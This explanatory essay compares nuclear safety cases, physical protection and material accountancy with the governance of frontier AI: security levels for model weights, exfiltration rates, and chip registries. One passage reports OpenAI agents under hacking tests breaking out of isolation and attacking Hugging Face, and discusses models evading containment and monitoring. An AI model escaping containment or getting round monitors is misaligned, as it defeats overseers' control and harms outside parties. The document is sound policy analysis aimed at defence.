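Japan dissolved both bodies in September 2012 and replaced them with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission whose members the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The new authority also took over security and, in 2013, safeguards, so Japan now has one regulator for safety, security and safeguards. Its July 2013 standards made protection against severe accidents compulsory and applied to existing plants. Every reactor needed the authority's approval before restarting.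 In 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

Other countries changed their plants as well. The IAEA's advisory groups describe extensive work to prepare for extreme natural events, supply emergency equipment, train staff to use it and monitor fuel pools. According to an IAEA guide (2016), the agency also revised its design requirements to take account of the accident. Equipment that is the last barrier to a large release must now have margins against hazards worse than those in the design basis.

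### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models. OpenAI wrote that the documents would ideally amount to safety cases, but called this an "aspirational north star" because new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

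In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI imposed this hold on itself, whereas a nuclear regulator can impose a similar one until a company proves its claims.

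OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. They recommend attacking the containment with partly trained versions of the model, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically when a serious alert occurs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

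By November OpenAI had gone further, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This is like a nuclear operator reviewing its own safety without needing a licence. OpenAI does not appear to want licensing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it said that the international standards it proposed in September were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models.

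OpenAI's leaders later proposed that every developer prove its protections adequate before its models pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open who would enforce this. Outsiders would also find the evidence hard to check. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are difficult to compare.

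Some legal duties already resemble periodic review. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if further training changes what a model can do. A six-month interval suits AI better than a ten-year one would. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these assessments mainly to models the company has released, while the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

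Defence in depth is harder to apply to AI than it first appears. OpenAI concluded from the attack that it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now combines isolation with monitoring, alignment and other controls. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. More capable models may also be better at escaping isolation, so greater capability could weaken several layers at once, as the flood did at Fukushima.

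*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) uses the IAEA's safety work as a model for international AI rules and argues for common safety norms as AI spreads across borders. Common norms would spare developers from conflicting national rules and make it harder for them to seek out the countries with the weakest ones. They would still leave open what a developer has to prove, a question the IAEA has had trouble with even for reactors. Its existing rules were written mostly for large water-cooled plants, so the IAEA proposed deriving requirements for very different designs from general safety goals and defence in depth. AI regulators could adopt that method more easily than the detailed standards.

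### No agreed list of accidents

The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed list of accidents that an AI developer must be able to withstand. Reactor engineers can build such a list because they know where the heat and radioactive material are and how either could escape. A general-purpose AI model can do harm through any task people give it and any system it can reach, and further training can change its behaviour.

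Testing before release has already missed important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods, which failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. Models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. Nuclear operators learn from experience in the same way, but this method identifies a type of accident only after something like it has happened.

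Data on AI failures are also scarce where they matter most. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These incidents range from privacy violations to security failures, and the total may grow simply because more people use AI or report problems. To calculate an incident rate, analysts would also need a measure of exposure comparable to the reactor-year. Training runs, hours of agent activity and numbers of users would each give a different rate. In addition, one flaw can affect every copy of a model at once.

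A numerical target for AI catastrophes would be premature. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises developers for setting specific thresholds without rigorous justification. A regulator could still borrow the older, deterministic part of the nuclear method and require a developer to assume that an agent tries to leave its test environment while one monitoring system is out of action. The developer would have to show that the remaining protections stop the agent before it reaches an outside network. The regulator would have to choose such cases by judgement and add to them after each serious incident or jump in capability. It would also need the power to apply new cases to models already in use, a power that Japan's nuclear regulator lacked over older reactors before 2011.

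## Protecting material according to what a thief could do with it

Just as safety engineers choose which accidents a plant must withstand, security planners choose which thefts to prevent and how capable a thief to expect. Protecting all material against every possible thief would be too expensive, so nuclear operators give the strongest protection to the material that would bring a thief closest to building a bomb.

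### The three categories

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) is the fifth revision of a document usually cited as INFCIRC/225. It sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and amount. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces the category thresholds for "unirradiated" material, which includes material from a reactor if it is no longer dangerously radioactive.

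| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
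| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so 10 kg corresponds to 250 kg of uranium in ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4%. No amount of such fuel is classed as Category I before use, because a thief would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it.

An item containing 2.5 kg of separated plutonium is in Category I. So is 2.5 kg of plutonium oxide powder, which contains about 2.2 kg of plutonium. Two items each containing 1.25 kg of separated plutonium would each be in Category II at different sites, but in the same vault they would count together as Category I. If the 2.5 kg of plutonium were still inside highly radioactive spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor, it would be in Category II, because the radiation could kill anyone who handled the fuel without heavy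 shielding.

An operator must keep Category III material in an area with limited access, detect intruders and have guards who can respond. Category II material belongs inside a protected area with a physical barrier and alarms. The operator searches people and vehicles, checks the trustworthiness of anyone who enters without an escort, and staffs an alarm station around the clock. Category I material needs a further inner area with its own barriers, alarms and a strong room for storage. Nobody should be alone with the material there.

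These categories concern theft. States grade protection against sabotage by how much harm a radioactive release could do, since a pool of spent fuel may be a very attractive target for a saboteur even if it is unattractive to a thief.

INFCIRC/225 is voluntary guidance, but exporters can make it binding. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper published by Australia's foreign ministry, some bilateral agreements require it for material supplied under them. The US export rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires recipient countries to provide protection at least comparable to that set out in the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. A government that exports advanced AI chips could similarly require buyers to protect the models they train on those chips.

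### Describing the attacker

An operator can judge from the category how attractive the material is, but also needs a description of the attacker to decide how thick the walls should be. The IAEA recommends that states write this description, called the design basis threat, for Category I material and for plants where sabotage could have severe consequences. It covers the attackers' numbers, weapons, explosives, vehicles, tools and skills, and any help they might have from people working at the site.

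The state writes this description because it has the intelligence services, and it keeps most of the description secret. The operator then has to show that the plant's defences would hold against the attacker it describes. The state is responsible for defending the plant against anyone stronger, such as a foreign army.

Much of the cost of security depends on how strong an attacker the rules assume, so the industry has an interest in that assumption. The NRC strengthened its design basis threat in 2003, after the September 2001 attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as though the NRC had considered what companies could reasonably defend against as well as what terrorists could do. AI companies would have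 the same incentive to argue for rules that assume a weaker attacker.

### Detection, delay and response

A vault door only delays a determined attacker. The delay gives guards time to arrive, but only if somebody knows the attack has begun. The basic rule of physical protection is that the delay remaining after detection must exceed the time the guards need to respond.

Suppose thieves climb a fence and head for a plutonium vault. The guards need ten minutes to check an alarm, reach the vault and take up positions.

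| Thieves' task after the fence | Minutes needed | Minutes left when the task begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 1 | 16 |
| Force the building door | 3 | 15 |
| Force the vault door | 8 | 12 |
| Collect the cans | 2 | 4 |
| Get back over the fence | 2 | 2 |

The guards take 10 minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds at the fence, the thieves still have 16 minutes of work left, so the guards arrive with six minutes to spare. If the first alarm sounds when the thieves break through the vault door, they need only four more minutes and escape. For the guards to arrive in time, the alarm has to sound within the first two minutes of the attack on the vault door. A taller fence outside the first sensor would not help, because it would delay the thieves before anyone knows they are there.

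Now suppose the design basis threat includes explosives that open the vault door in two minutes instead of eight. An alarm at the fence then leaves the guards exactly ten minutes, with no margin, and an alarm at the building door comes too late. The operator has to strengthen the vault or move the guards closer.

Sensors and guards can also fail. If the fence sensor detects 90% of intruders and a sensor on the building door independently detects 80%, at least one detects an intruder 98% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.2). If guards who arrive in time defeat the thieves in 85% of cases, the system stops thieves about 83% of the time.

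Alarms also help only if guards take them seriously. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. Sensors went off, but guards were used to false alarms and some cameras were broken, so the activists had time to paint slogans on the wall.

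### Thieves who work there

An employee can walk past the fence, the guards and most of the alarms, and can steal material a little at a time. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months, a few dozen grams at a time. Nobody at the plant noticed the loss. Police caught him by accident while arresting acquaintances of his who had stolen batteries.

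Defences against insiders therefore depend as much on managing staff as on physical barriers. Operators run repeated background checks, give access only to those who need it, and divide sensitive tasks so that no one can complete one alone. Under the two-person rule, two qualified people watch each other whenever anyone is near Category I material. Searches and radiation detectors at the exits are meant to catch anyone carrying material out, and accountancy may reveal losses that they miss. These measures are weaker against several insiders working together, or against a manager who can change the rules.

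### RAND's levels for model weights

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level adds to the measures in the level below. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts in security and AI, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each one.

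| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and attackers who try many targets at random | Encryption, access logs, a second check at login besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, control of copies, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Interfaces that prevent staff from copying weights, background checks, attack exercises by elite outsiders, two independent layers of defence |
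| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, processors that protect weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and several of its measures resemble nuclear ones. At least two people must approve a change to sensitive code. Staff with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months. RAND suggests that no more than 50 people have direct access on an isolated network and that no more than 20 be able to copy the weights. At SL4 the company also occasionally tests employees' integrity.

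RAND's security levels describe attackers and defences, so they are closer to a set of design basis threats than to the nuclear categories. RAND does not prescribe which models need SL3 and which need SL5, so a regulator who adopted the levels would still have to write the equivalent of the plutonium table.

The upper levels are also the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also warned that companies would find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil. Nuclear design basis threats have the same gap, because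 the state that writes one is unlikely to list itself as a threat.

### What companies have committed to

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company met SL3 in September 2024, though he did not assess each company individually. Some companies may not have met lower levels either. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

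In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The standard was designed to protect against sophisticated attackers outside government. It excluded some insiders with extensive access, whom RAND's similarly named SL3 is supposed to cover. The company listed more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

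Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. This is closer to a nuclear category table, because the capability determines the protection. However, SL4 was a recommendation for a future model, not a claim about the company's existing defences, and either company's level may have changed since 2025.

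Both documents are also the companies' own accounts. A nuclear regulator approves a plant's security plan, inspects the site and may observe mock attacks. RAND recommends outside penetration tests at SL2 and above, and at SL3 and above it recommends that elite teams do the testing with employee credentials and access to the code. But the company would hire these testers, and RAND does not offer its levels as a compliance regime. A government could appoint the testers itself and publish only whether the company passed.

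*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) turns RAND's definition of the top level, SL5, into more detailed requirements for AI data centres. It draws on American government standards, including those for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for equipment whose electronic emissions could reveal data. The document is a first revision, and is intended to be easy to update and to let developers work productively. The American think tank IFP has published a proposal by members of the RAND team for a national effort to reach SL5.

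### How long a stolen model takes to leave

The size of a model's weights can help protect them from theft, because a large file takes time to copy out. An intruder who reached a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) would need about 22 hours to extract it at 100 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original file used 16 bits per weight, stealing a usable version would take much less time.

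| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| All the weights at four bits each | 250 GB | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 62.5 GB | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |

Suppose staff review unusual traffic once a day and need an hour to cut the connection. In the worst case the intruder has 25 hours, enough to take the whole file at 100 megabits a second but only about 11 GB, or 1% of it, at 1 megabit a second. If nobody notices the traffic, the slower connection only delays the loss.

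RAND's SL4 is much stricter. For this level, RAND suggests hardware that limits all outgoing data each year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte file, the limit would be 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits a second. At that rate, even the smallest version in the table would take 15 months to copy out.

The limit is hard to combine with selling access to the model. Thirteen kilobits a second is enough for roughly 400 tokens (word fragments) a second, and a service with millions of users sends far more than that. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The limits look most practical for stored copies and research systems.

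Researchers need some output too. At SL3, RAND suggests that each could receive 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One disloyal researcher would need more than 20 years to take the 250 GB version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only five months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights a year. For the full file that is 10 GB, which is less than a single researcher's annual quota, so a regulator would have to set the total first and then divide it among the researchers.

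### Where the nuclear method stops working

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a later inventory will not reveal the theft. The company has to detect the access or the outgoing data during the copying, or find evidence in its logs. Logs that an intruder cannot alter are therefore more important for protecting weights than for protecting nuclear material in a vault.

States also prepare to find and recover stolen nuclear material, which is one reason guards and police keep pursuing thieves after they leave a site. Police can seize a computer holding stolen model weights, but they cannot know whether it held the only copy. Protecting weights therefore depends almost entirely on preventing theft, and an AI regulator has reason to demand a larger margin between detection and loss than a nuclear regulator would.

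The nuclear categories end at 15 grams of plutonium, and the IAEA asks only for prudent management of smaller amounts. There is no agreed minimum for model weights. RAND thinks 1% of a model may not be useful to a thief, but says this could change. It recommends setting limits on outgoing data as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. File size is a poor measure of danger, because a newer small model may be more capable than an older large one. RAND warns that if small models gain dangerous capabilities, limits on outgoing data may no longer delay a thief long enough.

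A thief can steal some of a model's value without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, so a thief can approximate a model by asking it many questions through an ordinary account. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of techniques for building better models, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. It proposes a separate set of five levels for these techniques and lists 44 ways to steal them. The thief still needs computing hardware to use them, as a bomb design requires nuclear material, but many companies and governments already own that hardware.

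Grades for AI models will also be less stable. The 2 kg threshold for plutonium has stayed the same since at least the 1980 convention on physical protection, because the physics of a weapon does not change. But a model's capabilities can grow when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools, and users may find a dangerous use months after release. A grade can also fall because, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer publishes the weights.

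Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, by which time someone may have stolen it. Governments have therefore used training compute as a provisional measure of risk. A regulator could set the first security grade from planned compute, before training begins, and lower it only when tests justify it. The regulator would need to review the grade after further training or the discovery of a new use. Raising the grade would not protect any copy stolen while it was low.

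## Counting the material

Leonid Smirnov's thefts at the Luch plant went unnoticed partly because he kept them within the processing losses that the plant's rules allowed. Any plant that processes uranium or plutonium loses track of a little in pipes, filters and waste, and an employee who knows how much the managers expect to lose can take about that much without being noticed. Operators try to keep that amount as small as possible through nuclear material accountancy and control, the practice of measuring, recording and controlling material so that losses can be detected. The IAEA uses the same accounts to detect whether a government is taking material in the same way.

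### How a plant closes its books

The operator first divides the site into material balance areas. An area may be a laboratory, a building or a whole plant. Staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area, and to determine what is inside when necessary. The IAEA's 2015 guide *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* recommends assigning each item to only one area and making one person responsible for the material in that area.

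Staff then measure the material by weighing it, analysing a sample chemically, or reading the radiation from a closed container. Chemical analysis is very accurate but uses up the sample, while radiation readings are quick and leave the item intact. Each time material arrives, leaves or moves, staff record its identity, location, composition and weight. They also record the method and uncertainty of the measurement, the date, and who did the work. The running total of these records is the book inventory.

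From time to time the operator checks its records against a physical inventory. Staff usually stop the process, clean out the equipment as far as they can, and count and measure what they find. No material may move between areas during the count, because staff might count it twice or miss it. If they measured and sealed a container earlier, they only need to check its identity and the seal.

Finally they close the balance by calculating the material unaccounted for (MUF):

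MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. The book inventory is 130 kg. Staff find only 128.5 kg, so the MUF is 1.5 kg.

In an area that holds only whole items, such as finished fuel assemblies, a nonzero MUF means an item is missing or a record is wrong. Where workers dissolve, grind or press the material, some MUF is normal. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* explains that the operator combines the measurement uncertainties of all four terms to find the MUF's uncertainty.

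In the example, suppose the standard error is 0.3 kg for each inventory and 0.6 kg each for receipts and shipments. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF is √(0.3² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.95 kg. If the errors are also normally distributed and nothing is missing, the MUF will exceed 1.645 standard errors, here 1.56 kg, only 5% of the time. An alarm set at that level would not go off for a MUF of 1.5 kg, even if someone had taken all of it.

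### A plant too large for its scales

The model safeguards agreement, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, aims for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA's figures for "timely" and "significant" appear in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005), a conference paper by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

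| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Unirradiated high enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg (about two fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor) | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself more time to detect a diversion of nuclear material in a state with an Additional Protocol, once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

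These goals are hard to meet at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the standard error of a yearly balance is about 80 kg. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm has to be set at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set it off only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be detected 95% of the time, a loss has to be another 132 kg larger, for a total of about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the probability of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

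The calculation assumes that the 1% error is the same for every batch, as when a scale always reads slightly high. Random, independent errors of 1% would largely cancel out, adding up to only about 4 kg over 400 batches of 20 kg. Real plants have errors of both kinds, and repeated measurement does not remove the shared ones.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho. Lyman reports Miller's result as 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, if the operator took one inventory a year. The IAEA had previously used a looser target based on what instruments could detect in practice, but left it out of its 1991 safeguards criteria. Supporters could say the omission raised the standard, while Lyman suspected that it hid how poor the method was. He also found that the IAEA still expected an error of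 1% for reprocessing plants in 2001.

### More balances, and cameras between them

If staff close the balance more often, less material passes through the plant between inventories, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer kilograms.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Standard error at 1% | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
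| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, a weekly balance would detect the loss of a single significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant, including the cleaning, takes about a week. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, estimating what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. Those estimates have errors too. If the plant holds 300 kg in process and operators measure it to within 1% at the start and end of each week, the smallest loss they can reliably detect rises from 5 kg to about 15 kg.

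Weekly tests with a 5% false alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year. A thief could take 160 grams a week, too little for any single balance to show, and have 8 kg within a year. Analysts look for such thefts by examining a series of balances together, but a measurement error common to all of them can look much like a steady small theft.

Seals and cameras help because they do not depend on weighing. An unbroken seal is evidence that a can still holds what staff measured last year. Cameras and radiation detectors on every route out of a vault can show that nobody removed a container, which makes measurement error a more likely explanation for a shortfall. But seals and cameras cannot show how much plutonium is in a pipe.

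A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan ran into that problem soon after it opened in 1988. Powder stuck to the inside of the sealed handling boxes, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the powder in place only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. Even if all of it was in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity, so the agency wanted the operator to cut them open. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Better equipment helped, but the case also shows how long an operator can delay when inspectors are reluctant to treat an unexplained difference as a violation.

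### One set of books, two suspects

The plant's accounts serve both security and safeguards. In *Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System*, a training course from the Los Alamos laboratory, West (2018) describes accounting as the main way to detect repeated thefts of small amounts. He gives the hypothetical example of a plant with excellent fences and guards, where the guards may still be unable to tell whether staff drove home with material at the end of a shift. After an armed raid, only the accounts can show exactly what the raiders took.

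| | Operator and national regulator | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Employee or outside thief | The state, possibly with the operator's help |
| Loss of concern | Even a single item | A significant quantity |
| Balance area | Often one step in the process | Often larger, and agreed with the state |
| Timing | Records close to real time, and an emergency count after an alarm | Periodic balances, with detection goals of one month to one year |
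| Location | Precise enough to find any item promptly | The balance area, with item locations listed at each inventory |
| Whose word is enough | No single employee's | Neither the operator's nor the state's |

Small areas help security staff because they narrow down where a loss happened and who had access. In its guide, the IAEA advises regulators to define how much missing material an operator must detect, and how quickly. Regulators could base the amounts on the physical protection categories, the highest of which starts at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium.

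Under the same guide, operators should treat the accountants as possible thieves. One employee might weigh a container while another, working independently, records the weight. The head of accounting should not answer to the managers who process the material. Accountants need permission to use the security systems, guards need permission to see the accounts, and nobody should take inventory alone. Operators should also guard against a dishonest computer administrator.

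Such controls are much weaker if the government orders the whole management to keep false books, because the weigher, the clerk and the auditor will then agree with one another. International inspectors therefore have to check the declared inventory themselves.

Sanders and colleagues class the basic accounting requirements of the model safeguards agreement as potential synergies with both safety and security. But they mark many of the provisions on the contents of records and reports as potential conflicts with security. A detailed list of what is stored where would be as useful to a thief as it is to an inspector.

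### The leak at THORP

In 2005 accountants at Sellafield in north-west England found that nuclear material was missing. It had leaked from a pipe, and had not been stolen or diverted. The site's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and piped the liquid into tanks, where staff measured how much uranium and plutonium had arrived. The tanks hung from supports so that staff could weigh them. One tank swayed when its contents were stirred, and a pipe connected to it eventually broke from metal fatigue. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* attributes the swaying to inconsistencies in the design and to a change in operations around 1997, when the company gave too little thought to the pipes.

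The pipe was leaking by August 2004. It broke completely in January 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, and the liquid escaped faster. In March the plant's safeguards department noticed that less material had reached the tank than the fuel should have contained. A camera lowered into the cell, a sealed concrete chamber, confirmed the leak on 19 or 20 April, depending on the account.

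Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that 83,000 litres had leaked. The liquid collected on the floor of the cell and stayed inside it. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the contents at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities of plutonium. Lyman, writing before the HSE had published its findings, gave 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium.

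The leak should have been detected much sooner. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes that the plant's safety case assumed staff would find and recover any leak within a few days. Several leak indicators were not working, and the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) says operators failed to monitor others. The company pleaded guilty to safety offences and was fined £500,000 plus costs.

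The accountants did better than the safety instruments, but they were slow by safeguards standards, which set a goal of one month for detecting a loss of separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Before the final break, the loss may have been too small to distinguish from measurement error. The company's review said its accounting system was not designed to track material closer to real time. Yet Lyman points out that in 2001 its safeguards staff and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational". He found no sign that the inspectors, who had access to the plant's data, noticed the leak any earlier.

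Nobody can tell from an accounting discrepancy alone what caused it. The missing plutonium at THORP could have been stolen, diverted, mismeasured or spilt, and each possibility would have concerned a different group of people. Whoever runs the accounts needs to report an unexplained loss to the safety, security and safeguards staff together, before anyone knows which of them should handle it.

### Chips as countable items

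AI chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. In nuclear terms, a data centre is an item area, where the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. The chips also come from very few firms. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

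A regulator would first need an equivalent of the significant quantity. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, about 3,200 chips could reach that total in 90 days. Fewer chips would be needed with each new generation, and a group with half as many chips could reach the same total in 180 days. A significant quantity of chips therefore has to specify a period of time, unlike a significant quantity of plutonium.

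Suppose 3,200 of the 100,000 chips listed at a data centre are missing. An auditor who picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Inspectors at any reprocessing plant would have to do much more work to come close to that chance of detecting missing material.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adapts the nuclear inventory list to AI as a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. That is a fair objection to an international scheme, but a national regulator could require such reports from companies on its own territory without a treaty.

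A list from one site does not show where a missing chip has gone. A registry would track each chip from the factory, with seller and buyer both recording every transfer. Belfield proposes starting with unique identifiers and a registry, then adding a chain of custody with random audits, and later building verification features into the chips.

### What smuggling reveals about registries

US export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips, but they are not a system of accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale or to detect diversion through third countries.

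The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024. The width of that range suggests that nobody was keeping complete accounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and said that workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company. In a case brought in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect after the real ones had gone to China.

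A registry that relied on printed serial numbers would miss both tricks. The auditor has to test that the object in the rack is a working chip and that it is the chip on the list. One way is to have the chip generate a response to a random challenge using a secret key stored inside it, which would serve much the same purpose as a seal on a plutonium can. The key would have to be very hard to extract or copy.

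A registry created now would also lack a reliable opening inventory, because companies have already sold millions of chips. It could track new chips reliably, but its records of older ones would be incomplete. That gap will matter less as the older chips wear out or fall behind. An owner could also hide a theft by reporting the stolen chips as broken. If 5% of 100,000 chips fail in a year, false reports would be hard to spot among 5,000 legitimate ones, so the regulator should ask for the broken chips or proof of their destruction.

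Even perfect accounts would cover only declared chips. They can show that a batch has disappeared from a legal buyer, which export authorities often can't establish today, but investigators still have to find it.

### Computation and weights

A regulator can know where the chips are without knowing how they are being used. It can only estimate how much computation they perform, just as with plutonium in a pipe. Over a year, 100,000 chips at the rate above could carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. A 1% error in accounting for their use would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide a training run above the EU threshold.

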